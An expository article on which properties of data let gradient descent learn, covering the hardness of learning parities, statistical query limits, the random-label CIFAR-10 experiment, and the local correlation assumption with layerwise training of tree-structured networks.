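# Which properties of natural data make gradient-based learning succeed or fail

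## Why success must depend on the data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, which are chosen during training using examples. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "frog", and the network should learn to label inputs outside the training set correctly. The standard training method, gradient descent, repeatedly changes all the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the average error on the examples. This method works on photographs, recorded speech and text. But training a network is intractable in the worst case, meaning that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, there are data for which no algorithm finds good weights in a feasible time.

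Both facts can hold only if the data people care about have some property that worst-case data lack. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) proposed looking for a property of data distributions that determines whether learning is easy or hard. Researchers have suggested several candidates. Small parts of the input may predict the label. The label may depend on few variables at a time, or on parts that consist of smaller parts. Nearby pixels or words may depend mostly on each other, the data may lie near a surface of few dimensions, or the statistics of the inputs may line up with the label. Which property matters is still an open question. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) starts from this question and concludes that, since some targets provably defeat gradient descent, any account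 of training that would work equally well for arbitrary targets must be missing something.

### Data, target and success

CIFAR-10, an old benchmark, holds 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use it to lay out the standard framework. An input $x$ is the list of pixel values of one image and $y$ is its label. Every pair $(x, y)$, in training or afterwards, comes independently from the same unknown probability law $\mathcal{D}$, the data distribution. What matters for a classifier $f$ is its true risk, the chance of a mistake on a fresh pair:

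$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(f) = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[f(x) \neq y].$$

A learner can measure only the training error, which is the share of mistakes on the sample in hand.

The data distribution consists of the input distribution and the target function $h$, which assigns the correct label to each input. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) gives evidence that neither a well-behaved input distribution nor a simple target is enough on its own for learning to succeed. Even when the inputs follow a smooth distribution such as a Gaussian, the gradient contains almost no information about the target if the target applies a periodic function to a weighted sum of the inputs. Conversely, for each of a class of simple targets, there are input distributions on which a broad family of algorithms must fail, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. This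 family includes gradient descent after a common preprocessing step that equalises the variances of the inputs.

Let $p_w(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $w$, and let $\ell$ be a loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the label $h(x)$. The average loss is $F_h(w) = \mathbb{E}_x[\ell(p_w(x), h(x))]$, and each step of gradient descent updates the weights by $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla F_h(w_t)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ is unknown, so practitioners replace the expectation with an average over a small random batch of examples. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, and it uses noisy estimates of the true gradient.

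Success means reaching low true risk with a number of examples and steps at most polynomial in the input size. A perfect score on the training set does not count. Success can be either weak learning, which means predicting slightly better than the best constant guess, or strong learning, which means predicting with arbitrarily small error.

### Expressing a rule and finding it

When a network fails on hard data, the reason is almost never that no setting of the weights would fit, but that a good setting is hard to find. Abbe and Sandon (2020) recall in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that a network of moderate size can express any function that a computer can evaluate in moderate time. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) cite a classical result that minimising the training error of a network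 with just two hidden units is NP-hard, even when such a network produced the labels and a perfect setting therefore exists.

Under an assumption of the kind that cryptography relies on, *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) shows that no efficient algorithm can learn small networks of depth three, even when the inputs are independent fair bits or standard Gaussian numbers. This suggests that neither benign inputs nor a better algorithm would fully remove the difficulty. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) reported that the known efficient algorithms with guarantees covered only networks of depth two, and required assumptions on both the weights and the inputs.

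### The parity problem

These proofs tend to use contrived targets. One hard target is simple enough to follow by hand and is the standard example of a rule that is easy to express but hard to learn with gradient-based methods.

The input is a string of $n$ bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and all $2^n$ strings are equally likely. The label depends on a fixed subset $S$ of $k$ positions, which the learner doesn't know. It is the product of the bits at those positions, $\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$, which is $+1$ if the number of $-1$s among them is even and $-1$ if it is odd. Flipping any one of these bits therefore flips the label, while the other bits have no effect on it.

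Take $n = 128$ and $k = 5$. There are

$$\binom{128}{5} = 264{,}566{,}400 \approx 2.6 \times 10^8$$

candidate subsets. Each labelled example rules out about half of the wrong candidates still standing, so some thirty examples usually contain enough information to single out the right one. Computation is no barrier either: over the arithmetic of odd and even, the examples form a system of linear equations, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method, solves it from a little more than $n$ examples. Nor is expression. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, give a network with $k + 1$ hidden units that computes the parity exactly, here six units. (The units are of the usual ReLU type, which output $\max(0, z)$ for a weighted sum $z$.) So a solution exists, the data determine it, and a fast algorithm finds it. Gradient descent still gets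 nowhere.

### Why the gradient is nearly blind

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, located the reason in the gradient itself. Their argument has four steps.

Start with the correlation between two parities, the average of their product. Bits that $S$ and $S'$ share appear twice and square to one, so what remains is the product of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two sets. Those bits are independent and average to zero. Hence

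$$\mathbb{E}_x[\chi_S(x)\,\chi_{S'}(x)] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S = S' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Distinct parities are orthogonal, so a guess with four of the five positions right predicts the label no better than a guess with none right. A learner therefore cannot tell from a wrong guess how close it is to the right one.

Next, write out the gradient for the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(p_w(x) - h(x))^2$. With $g(x)$ for the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights,

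$$\nabla F_h(w) = \mathbb{E}_x[p_w(x)\,g(x)] - \mathbb{E}_x[h(x)\,g(x)].$$

The first term is the same whichever parity is the target. Everything the gradient reveals about the target sits in the second.

The second term's component for weight $j$ is the correlation between the target $h$ and the function $g_j$. The candidate targets are parities, which are mutually orthogonal functions of length one. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared correlations of $g_j$ with all the candidates sum to at most its squared length, $\mathbb{E}_x[g_j(x)^2]$, so $g_j$ cannot correlate appreciably with many parities at once.

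Finally, average over the set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidates and add up the weights:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big\| \mathbb{E}_x[h(x)\,g(x)] \big\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\|g(x)\|^2}{|\mathcal{H}|} = \frac{G^2}{|\mathcal{H}|}.$$

The part of the gradient that depends on the target has an average squared length of at most $G^2$ divided by the number of candidate targets, where $G$ is the typical length of the output's gradient on a single example. The argument holds for networks of any depth, width or layout, and a variant covers the usual classification losses.

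For 128 bits, five of them relevant, the square root of $2.6 \times 10^8$ is about 16,000, so the signal is typically no more than 1/16,000 of $G$. The sampling noise in a gradient averaged over $b$ examples is roughly $G/\sqrt{b}$. For a batch of 128, that is about $G/11$, more than a thousand times the signal. By this rough estimate, the batch would need hundreds of millions of examples before the signal stood out from the noise, even though thirty examples are enough to determine the solution.

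Experiments are consistent with this. In *The Implications of Local Correlation on Learning Some Deep Functions* (2020), Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained a network with 128 hidden units on this problem using Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. Training failed completely, but it succeeded when each bit was slightly biased towards $+1$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the secret subset have any size, which gives $2^n$ candidates, and trained networks with ten times as many hidden units as input bits. By about 30 bits, accuracy no longer rose above chance in a reasonable time.

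### How much "fails" means

The bound still allows gradient-based learning of parities on a few bits. It shrinks as the number of candidates grows, but when $k$ is small there are only about $n^k$ candidates. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four bits out of ten to thirty. With a suitable step size, every kind solved the problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the random trials. Their analysis shows that this was not luck, because the relevant weights grow slowly throughout the long stretch in which the error looks flat. The computation needed rises roughly as $n$ to a power proportional to $k$, so learning is feasible for parities of two or three bits but hopeless for parities of twenty.

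*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) summarises a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks of bounded width and depth need on the order of $n^{k-1}$ steps on fresh examples to learn a parity of $k$ bits. For the running example that is $128^4$, or about 270 million steps, which is close to the number of candidates. Theorists have proved the conjecture only under particular assumptions.

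The size of $G$ leaves another loophole, because a wide enough network can have a very large gradient. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes such a network, which has a separate group of $k$ hidden units for every subset of $k-1$ positions and can identify any $k$-bit parity from a single round of fairly coarse gradients. The network still has to search through the candidates, but it does so with more hidden units instead of more training time. With 128 bits and $k = 5$, it has some 53 million hidden units.

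Gradients are only partly to blame for the difficulty of learning parities. Gaussian elimination breaks down once a small share of the labels is wrong, and then no known method does much better than brute force. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), no current algorithm learns noisy sparse parities in time $n^{o(k)}$, that is, with an exponent that grows more slowly than $k$. When labels are imperfect, gradient descent on a short parity is close to the best known approach.

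Furman and colleagues studied tree tensor networks, a simplified model that can express every parity but that gradient descent cannot efficiently train to learn them. For parity, they found a saddle point halfway to the solution. The loss around it is flatter the more bits there are, as one would expect from a vanishing signal. Bad local minima, the usual popular explanation, do not cause the failure. Furman and colleagues proved that whenever the model can express the target, every local minimum of smallest norm is a global one.

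### Statistical queries and the precision caveat

The derivation above bounds a signal, but proving failure also depends on the fact that gradients are noisy or of limited precision. A learner with exact gradients could in principle detect a deviation of one part in 16,000, or one part in $10^{30}$.

The statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, makes this precise. The learner cannot see individual examples. It submits a function $\phi(x, y)$ with values between $-1$ and $1$ and receives a number within a tolerance $\tau$ of the average $\mathbb{E}[\phi(x, y)]$. A gradient is a list of such averages, one per weight, so gradient descent with approximate gradients is a learner of this kind. By the Pythagorean argument, a single query can correlate more strongly than $\tau$ with at most $1/\tau^2$ parities. For the rest, the reply can be the same number whichever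 one is the target, so each query eliminates at most $1/\tau^2$ candidates. With $2^n$ candidates, the learner needs exponentially many queries unless $\tau$ is exponentially small.

Without the condition on noise, the conclusion can reverse. Abbe and Sandon designed a network, with specific initial weights that do not depend on the target, in which gradient descent on one example at a time imitates any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. It learns parities almost perfectly and tolerates a modest amount of noise. They also prove the opposite for gradients averaged over the whole distribution. With fewer than $2^{n/10}$ steps and noise of variance at least $2^{-n/10}$, no polynomial-size network, whatever its initial weights, gets noticeably above 50% accuracy on random parities when $n$ is large. (The theorem also caps the step size and the gradients, at exponentially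 large values.) The results differ because a single example pairs particular bits with their label, while averaging over all examples cancels nearly all the information this pairing would provide.

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues showed that what gradient descent can learn depends on the batch size and the precision of the gradients. Suppose the computer rounds each entry of the gradient to a multiple of $\rho$, on a scale from $-1$ to $1$, and averages over $b$ examples. If $b\rho < 1/8$, gradient descent can imitate any learning algorithm that works from samples. If $b\rho^2$ is large compared with the logarithm of the problem's size, it can do no more than statistical queries can. For a batch of 128, the first condition requires a precision finer than 1/1,024, which ordinary computer arithmetic easily provides. At 1/1,024, the second condition holds only for batches of well over a million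 examples. Theory therefore does not rule out learning parities in much practical training.

The escape from this argument depends on initial weights that amount to a hand-built computer program. It has not appeared in experiments with ordinary random weights, and Shoshani and Shamir have proved a matching result for a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with Gaussian initial weights and Gaussian noise added to each step. For any fixed parity on $k$ bits, even the parity of all the bits, the network stays exponentially close to useless unless the number of steps or some other resource is exponential in $k$. This also fills a gap in the statistical query argument, which shows that every algorithm fails on some parity, but not that it fails on any particular one. However, the theorem uses a simplified loss, and its constants are large. With 1,000 hidden units and noise of variance one, it applies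 only to parities over more than a thousand bits, while real networks already struggle at thirty. The evidence therefore supports the qualified claim that gradient-based learning fails on long parities when the inputs are uniform, the initial weights are ordinary and the gradients carry some noise.

### One network, two sets of labels

Parity shows that gradient-based learning fails on some targets, and an experiment with real photographs shows how its success depends on the data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one. The images, architecture and training settings stayed the same. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the training set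 both times. On new images it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, where blind guessing gives 10%. Fitting the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. As the share of corrupted labels grew, accuracy on new images declined steadily.

This was a problem for theory at the time because the leading explanations of good performance relied on the size of the network, its regularisation (devices that discourage overfitting) or the stability of the algorithm. These were the same in both runs, so they could not explain the difference in outcome. The puzzle remains ten years later. A common reply is that gradient descent prefers the simplest function that fits the training set. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects this sort of simplicity with low error on new inputs. Whether simple functions predict well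 depends on the targets, which are part of the data.

No learner could have beaten 10% in the random-label experiment, because there was no rule to find. Parity is more informative because a rule exists and a handful of examples determine it, yet gradient descent still misses it. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that a network trained on random labels still learns properties of the distribution of the images. In some conditions this helps when the network later trains on real labels, and in others it hurts.

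### Better than chance, and four questions

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz observed in their 2020 paper that the proofs behind these hardness results rule out even weak learning, meaning that no efficient algorithm does even slightly better than random guessing. Since beating chance is usually trivial in natural tasks, including ones people consider difficult, they concluded that the hardness results have no bearing on natural data. That goes a little too far, because parity is still useful as a control. If a proposed property holds for long parities on uniform bits, it cannot be what makes learning succeed. But the observation does identify a difference between natural and worst-case data, without relying on a theory of why they differ.

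On a fixed distribution, weak learning does not guarantee strong learning. Boosting turns a weak learner into a strong one, but it does so by repeatedly reweighting the examples, and it needs the learner to beat chance on every resulting distribution. Suppose the first bit of the input decides which of two rules sets the label. When it is $+1$, the label equals the second bit, and when it is $-1$, the label is a long parity of unknown later bits. Always predicting the second bit easily gives 75% accuracy, but removing the remaining 25% error is as hard as learning the parity. A property that explains success must therefore explain how learning reaches small error, not only how it beats chance.

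Four questions test whether a proposed property of the data explains why learning succeeds. First, is the property sufficient, meaning that gradient-based learning provably reaches low error in feasible time whenever it holds, and for which networks and algorithms? Shamir's results show that smooth inputs, for example, are not sufficient. Second, is the property necessary, or can networks also learn from data that lack it? Third, can researchers measure it on real data? This is difficult because several definitions refer to the intermediate steps of the target function, and nobody knows the target function for natural images. Fourth, does learning change when an experimenter adds or removes the property and leaves the rest of the data alone? Zhang and colleagues ran an intervention of this type by randomising the labels, but that destroys every relation between image and label at once, so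 the result doesn't show which relations the network had been using.

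## Local correlation: when small parts of the input predict the label

A slight bias in the input bits makes the five-bit parity learnable without changing the labeling rule. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz traced the difference to a property they call local correlation. They proposed that gradient-based learning succeeds when small parts of the input, and the intermediate results the target function uses to compute the label, each predict the label better than the best constant guess.

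### Parity with biased bits

Keep the 128 bits and the five relevant positions, but let each bit be $+1$ with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The average of a bit is now $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ instead of zero. Number the relevant bits 1 to 5 and multiply the first of them by the label $y = x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5$. Since $x_1$ squares to one, it drops out:

$$\mathbb{E}[x_1 y] = \mathbb{E}[x_2]\,\mathbb{E}[x_3]\,\mathbb{E}[x_4]\,\mathbb{E}[x_5] = 0.2^4 = 0.0016.$$

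Two quantities with values $\pm 1$ agree with probability $(1 + \text{correlation})/2$, where correlation means the average of their product. So $x_1$ equals the label with probability 0.5008. This is slightly better than always guessing $+1$, which is right with probability 0.50016 because the label averages $0.2^5 = 0.00032$. An irrelevant bit is independent of the label and agrees with it with probability 0.500032, so it does worse than the constant guess. With fair bits, all these averages are zero, so they don't distinguish relevant bits from irrelevant ones.

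A learner can therefore find the secret subset by testing the bits one at a time. Roughly 400,000 examples bring the sampling noise down to the size of this signal, against hundreds of millions by the same kind of estimate for fair bits. Products of several relevant bits predict the label better still:

| Predictor | Correlation with the label | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Always $+1$ | 0.00032 | 50.016% |
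| One relevant bit | 0.0016 | 50.08% |
| Product of two | 0.008 | 50.4% |
| Product of three | 0.04 | 52% |
| Product of four | 0.2 | 60% |
| Product of all five | 1 | 100% |

In the experiment by Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, the same small network that stayed at chance on fair bits reached perfect test accuracy on these biased bits within 10,000 steps. The failure on fair bits holds only for that training budget, since Barak and colleagues found that networks eventually learn short parities on fair bits.

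Networks that learn a parity from biased inputs can still make errors on fair ones, where each bit is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, studied parities of 20 bits out of 100. If each bit is $+1$ with probability 0.95, a single relevant bit has a correlation of $0.9^{19} \approx 0.135$ with the label, which is strong for such a long parity. Fully connected networks reached zero training loss on such data but made many errors on fair bits. Typical training strings contained about 95 values of $+1$, and strings with about 50 practically never occurred, so nothing in training determined what the network should output on them. When Cornacchia and Mossel trained first on biased bits, which reveal which bits are relevant, and then on fair ones, the network learned the parity on fair bits as well. They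 proved that for parities on an even number of bits, this two-stage training takes polynomial time however long the parity is.

Local correlation also helps methods that don't use gradients, because any method that builds a solution from small pieces needs some sign that a piece is right. ID3, a classical method for growing a decision tree by repeatedly splitting on the most informative single variable, also fails on parities of uniformly random bits. *ID3 Learns Juntas for Smoothed Product Distributions* (Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach, 2019) showed that, among distributions with independent bits, the uniform distribution is nearly the only one on which ID3 fails to learn parities of about $\log n$ bits.

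### Trees of gates

To go beyond parity, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz needed targets with intermediate results. They chose tree-structured Boolean circuits. The input has $n = 2^d$ bits, which are the leaves of a full binary tree of depth $d$. Neighbouring bits feed a gate, which is any function that takes two bits and returns one. Neighbouring gates feed a gate on the next level, and so on up to a single gate that outputs the label. Write $z_{i,j}$ for the value at position $j$ of level $i$, with the inputs at level $d$ and the label at level 0. Then

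$$z_{d,j} = x_j, \qquad z_{i,j} = \gamma_{i,j}(z_{i+1,2j-1},\, z_{i+1,2j}), \qquad y = z_{0,1},$$

where $\gamma_{i,j}$ is the gate at that position. For 128 bits, the tree has seven levels of gates and 127 gates in all.

Such a tree can compute any parity. A gate multiplies its two inputs if relevant bits lie below both, passes on one input if relevant bits lie below only that one, and outputs a constant if none lie below either. The family is still narrow, because each input bit enters the computation only once. It contains on the order of $6^n$ functions, out of the $2^{2^n}$ possible functions of $n$ bits.

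Some gates have no effect on the label, and the assumption exempts them. The influence $\mathcal{I}_{i,j}$ is the probability that flipping $z_{i,j}$ flips the label when the values at level $i$ are independent fair bits. Name the two labels so that $\mathbb{E}[y] \ge 0$. The local correlation assumption then states that there is some $\Delta > 0$ such that

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[z_{i,j}\, y]\big| > \mathbb{E}[y] + \Delta \qquad \text{for every } i, j \text{ with } \mathcal{I}_{i,j} \neq 0.$$

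The assumption requires every influential bit and every influential gate, or its negation, to predict the label with accuracy at least $\Delta/2$ higher than that of the best constant guess. For the biased parity, the single bits are the weakest predictors in the table, so the assumption holds for any $\Delta$ below $0.0016 - 0.00032 = 0.00128$.

The assumption requires a weak predictor at every point of the computation, including points that no one can observe in the data. This is how it can turn weak learning into strong learning. The earlier example of a label that switches between an easy rule and a long parity violates the assumption, because the bits of the parity have no correlation with the label.

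### Training one layer at a time

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz analyse a network with the same tree structure as the target. It replaces each gate with a neural gate, a small network with two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLU units and an output clipped to the range from $-1$ to $1$. Four hidden units are enough to reproduce any gate. The weights from the hidden units to the output are fixed at random values of $\pm 1$, and training changes only the weights into the hidden units.

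Training proceeds from the inputs upwards. For 128 bits, it begins with the 64 neural gates that read the input. The algorithm averages their outputs into one number $\hat{y}$ and uses gradient descent to reduce

$$\max(1 - y\hat{y},\, 0) + \lambda\,|1 + \hat{y}|,$$

as if this average had to predict the final label by itself. The first term rewards agreement with the label, and the second, with a small tuned constant $\lambda$, breaks ties. After enough steps the algorithm freezes these weights, feeds the 64 outputs into the next 32 neural gates and trains those in the same way. Seven rounds complete the network. The averaging is a convenience, since training every neural gate separately against the label would give the same result.

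The general theorem requires two conditions besides correlation. First, once a gate's output is known, its two inputs must carry no further information about the label. Second, any pair of values that a gate ever receives must occur with probability at least $\epsilon$, which excludes very rare patterns. Independent input bits that satisfy the local correlation assumption automatically meet both conditions, with $\epsilon \ge \Delta^2/4$.

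Under these conditions, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the trained network computes the target correctly on every input that can occur, provided that the number of examples exceeds

$$\frac{2^{11}}{\epsilon^2\Delta^2}\,\log\frac{8nd}{\delta}.$$

The number of steps per layer is also polynomial in $n$, $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\Delta$, so weak predictors at every gate combine to give an exact solution.

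The guarantee is loose at practical sizes. For the biased five-bit parity, $\Delta$ is about 0.00128 and $\epsilon$ is 0.16, so the formula requires more than 600 billion examples for 99% confidence. The ordinary network in the experiment reached perfect accuracy in 10,000 steps, which would use 600 billion examples only if each batch held 60 million. An exhaustive search would try only 265 million subsets. The theorem becomes useful when the parity's length grows with the input. For parities on $\log n$ bits, the number of subsets grows faster than any polynomial in $n$, while the number of examples the theorem requires stays polynomial.

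### How correlation shapes a gate

A neural gate has only four possible inputs: $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Any two of these vectors are perpendicular or opposite. A ReLU unit that responds to one pattern outputs zero on the opposite one, and changing its weights along one pattern does not affect its response to a perpendicular one. Therefore, only examples in which the gate's input is $p$ change a hidden unit's response to $p$, and training can set the four outputs almost independently.

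The proof follows the gradient for one pattern. As long as the output has not reached the clipping limit, the force on it is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \lambda)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{pair} = p\}\big] = q_p\;\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\lambda)\,\mathbf{1}\{z = \gamma(p)\}\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise, $z$ is the output of the true gate, and $q_p$ is the probability of the pattern among all cases with that output. The equality uses the condition that the inputs of a gate say nothing more about the label once its output is known. It has a useful consequence: all patterns that the true gate maps to $+1$ receive a force of the same sign, and so do all patterns that it maps to $-1$. Correlation with the label ensures that the two signs differ.

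In the biased parity, one gate multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$. When their product is $+1$, the label is $x_3x_4x_5$ and averages $0.008$. When the product is $-1$, the label averages $-0.008$. The theorem sets $\lambda = \mathbb{E}[y] + \Delta/4$, here 0.00064, which is between these two averages. Gradient descent therefore raises the neural gate's outputs for $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and lowers the other two until all four reach their limits. The neural gate then multiplies its inputs, even though no training example included the true gate's value. If the correlation is negative, the neural gate learns the negation of the true gate, and the next level compensates by learning a gate with that input flipped. The top gate's output is the label itself, so the final sign is correct. The condition on rare patterns ensures that a finite sample contains enough cases of each input pattern to estimate whether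 the gate's output for it should rise or fall.

With fair bits, the label averages zero whether $x_1x_2$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Training pushes all four outputs of the neural gate in the same direction, so the gate becomes constant. This is harmless if the true gate has no influence on the label. Otherwise, later layers can't recover the lost information, because they receive only the constant.

A single fair bit is enough to cause this. Suppose $x_1$ is fair and the other four relevant bits keep their bias. Any gate without $x_1$ below it has zero correlation with the label, because the factor $\mathbb{E}[x_1] = 0$ remains in the product. The lowest layer discards every relevant bit except $x_1$ and possibly its immediate neighbour, and training fails.

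The gradient formula also shows that the assumption is stricter than the algorithm needs. If $\lambda$ equals the label's average, the force for patterns with gate value $s$ is proportional to $s \cdot \mathrm{Cov}(z, y)$, where the covariance is $\mathbb{E}[zy] - \mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[y]$. Any nonzero covariance separates the patterns, whether or not the gate predicts the label better than a constant guess. Suppose the label is $-1$ only when four fair bits are all $+1$. The label averages 7/8, and the gate that detects whether the first two bits are both $+1$ has a correlation of size only 5/8, so the assumption fails by a wide margin. Yet the label averages 1/2 when that gate is on and 1 when it is off. A $\lambda$ slightly above 7/8 falls between these values, and the layerwise algorithm learns the gate. The difference between what the assumption requires and what the algorithm needs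 matters whenever one label is rare, because it is then hard to predict better than a constant guess, even from informative parts of the input.

### Which data satisfy the assumption

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that two families of data satisfy their conditions. The first generalises the biased parity to independent bits whose probabilities of being $+1$ are each at least $\xi$ away from 0, 1/2 and 1. Every influential gate computes the product of some of the relevant bits, and its correlation with the label is the product of the averages of the remaining relevant bits. The gate's margin over the constant guess is at least $(2\xi)^k$. For a fixed $\xi$ and $k = \log_2 n$, this bound equals $n$ to a fixed negative power, so the layerwise algorithm learns the parity in polynomial time.

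The 2019 paper describes these as most product distributions (distributions with independent bits), but whether that is true depends on $\xi$. If each bit's probability is chosen at random between 0 and 1, all five relevant bits of the running example satisfy the condition with $\xi = 0.1$ in only about 8% of cases. With $\xi = 0.01$, the share rises to about 82%, but the guaranteed margin drops from 0.00032 to about $3 \times 10^{-9}$.

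In the second family the bits depend on each other. The circuit contains only AND and OR gates and their negations, and the data come from running it backwards. A fair coin flip sets the label. The procedure then picks uniformly at random among the input patterns that make the top gate output that label. Each value in the pattern becomes the required output of a gate one level down, and the process repeats until it reaches the input bits.

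Malach and Shalev-Shwartz showed that the size of the correlation with the label shrinks by exactly one third per level. If an AND gate must output $+1$, both of its inputs are $+1$. If it must output $-1$, three input patterns are possible, and a given input is $+1$ in one of them. The probability that the input is $+1$ therefore differs by $1 - 1/3 = 2/3$ between the two cases, and the same is true for OR gates. After $d$ levels, the correlation between a single input bit and the label has size $(2/3)^d$. With 128 bits and seven levels, that is about 0.059, so one bit or its negation predicts the label with 52.9% accuracy. For $n$ input bits, $d = \log_2 n$, so the correlation shrinks only as $n^{-0.585}$.

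The construction leaves out gates that multiply their inputs, because a single such gate would remove the correlation between each input and the label. Two input patterns produce each possible output, and each input is $+1$ in one pattern and $-1$ in the other.

The result is weaker than it sounds because the procedure tailors the data to the circuit. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge that every circuit has a trivially easy distribution, such as one that always produces the same example, and they stress that recovering the circuit exactly is harder. Still, the theorem does not cover AND/OR circuits whose inputs come from other distributions.

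The second family does yield a result about depth, because one of its AND/OR circuits computes a function that no small network with one hidden layer can reproduce. The circuit splits its input into two halves of $m^3$ bits each, and a one-hidden-layer network with bounded weights needs at least $2^{\Omega(m)}$ units to get every input right by a fixed margin. The proof combines a known lower bound from communication complexity with the observation that the output tables of small shallow networks have a simple algebraic structure. Deep networks trained layer by layer learn the same function in polynomial time on the circuit's top-down data. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz believed this was the first case in which a gradient-based method provably learns a function that shallow networks cannot efficiently express. Their corollary gives the lower bound as $2^{\Omega(n)}$, but since $m = (n/2)^{1/3}$,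 the theorem supports only $2^{\Omega(n^{1/3})}$, which still grows faster than any polynomial. The bound applies only to getting every input right, so a small shallow network might still be right on nearly all inputs.

### A known tree and an unusual training method

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published the 2020 paper by Malach and Shalev-Shwartz along with its reviews. The reviewers found the theorems plausible and the property natural, but objected that the setting differs from ordinary deep learning. One wrote that the paper starts from a realistic assumption and then proves a result about an unrealistic class of functions. The network has the target's tree built in, so training only has to find the gates. Other reviewers pointed out that practitioners rarely train one layer at a time and asked whether the result extends to training all layers together.

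In a reply published with the NeurIPS reviews, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz compared the known tree to the prior knowledge that engineers build into convolutional networks and transformers. They also expected similar results for joint training, though with a much more complicated analysis. The comparison with convolutional networks is loose, because such a network encodes the general idea that nearby pixels belong together, whereas the theorem requires the exact wiring of the target.

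How much the wiring reveals about the target depends on the kind of target. It reveals nothing about a parity, because multiplication works in any order and so any binary tree over the inputs can compute any parity. The algorithm must still discover which bits matter. For AND/OR circuits, the tree does contain information about the target, but an older result for these circuits doesn't require knowing the tree.

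*Learning Probabilistic Read-once Formulas on Product Distributions* (Schapire, 1994) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for learning tree-structured circuits in which each variable appears once, called read-once formulas. The formulas use AND, OR and NOT, the input bits are independent, and the algorithm receives only labelled examples. It first estimates each variable's covariance with the label and discards variables whose covariance is close to zero. To work out the tree, it then uses the covariances of single variables and a similar quantity for pairs to compute a ratio for each pair. This ratio depends only on the gate where the two variables meet, so comparing the ratios within a group of three variables shows which two meet deepest in the tree. Finally, the algorithm estimates the remaining parameters. It tolerates random errors in the labels, the inputs and the gates.

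Schapire did not have to assume correlation, because he could prove it. With bits written as 0 and 1, and $p_i$ for the probability that $x_i = 1$, the covariance of a variable with the output $f$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, f) = p_i(1-p_i)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

In a read-once formula of AND, OR and NOT gates, switching a given variable on can only push the output in one direction, whatever the other variables are. Its effects therefore cannot cancel, and a variable that often affects the output must correlate with it unless the variable is nearly constant. In a parity, switching a bit on raises the output for half of the settings of the other bits and lowers it for the rest, and with fair bits these effects cancel exactly. Requiring local correlation is therefore a restriction for parities but not for AND/OR formulas. Even for AND/OR formulas, independence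 of the inputs matters. Schapire contrasts his result with an earlier theorem by Kearns and Valiant that no efficient algorithm learns read-once formulas on arbitrary distributions.

Schapire's algorithm answers the objection about the tree, but it is not a neural network, so it does not answer the one about training. The gradient-based theorem covers parity gates and some dependent inputs, which Schapire's algorithm does not handle.

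In *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) studied gradient-based learning without the tree. Their target is any function of $k$ bits out of $d$, where $k$ stays fixed as $d$ grows, and they train an ordinary fully connected network with one hidden layer. Each input bit has its own random bias of up to $\eta$. They proved that, with high probability over these biases, every relevant bit has a covariance with the label that does not shrink as $d$ grows. Training then needs about $d^2$ examples for any such function, although this number also contains a factor of $1/\eta$ to a power proportional to $k$.

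The proof still assumes that the layers are trained one after the other, but in the accompanying experiment Cornacchia and colleagues trained both together on the target $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$, with between 50 and 175 input bits. On fair bits, where only $x_1$ correlates with the target, the error fell quickly at first and then plateaued. As the biases grew, the plateaus disappeared, and the training time rose more slowly with the number of bits. This suggests that correlation helps ordinary training too, at least for functions of a few bits.

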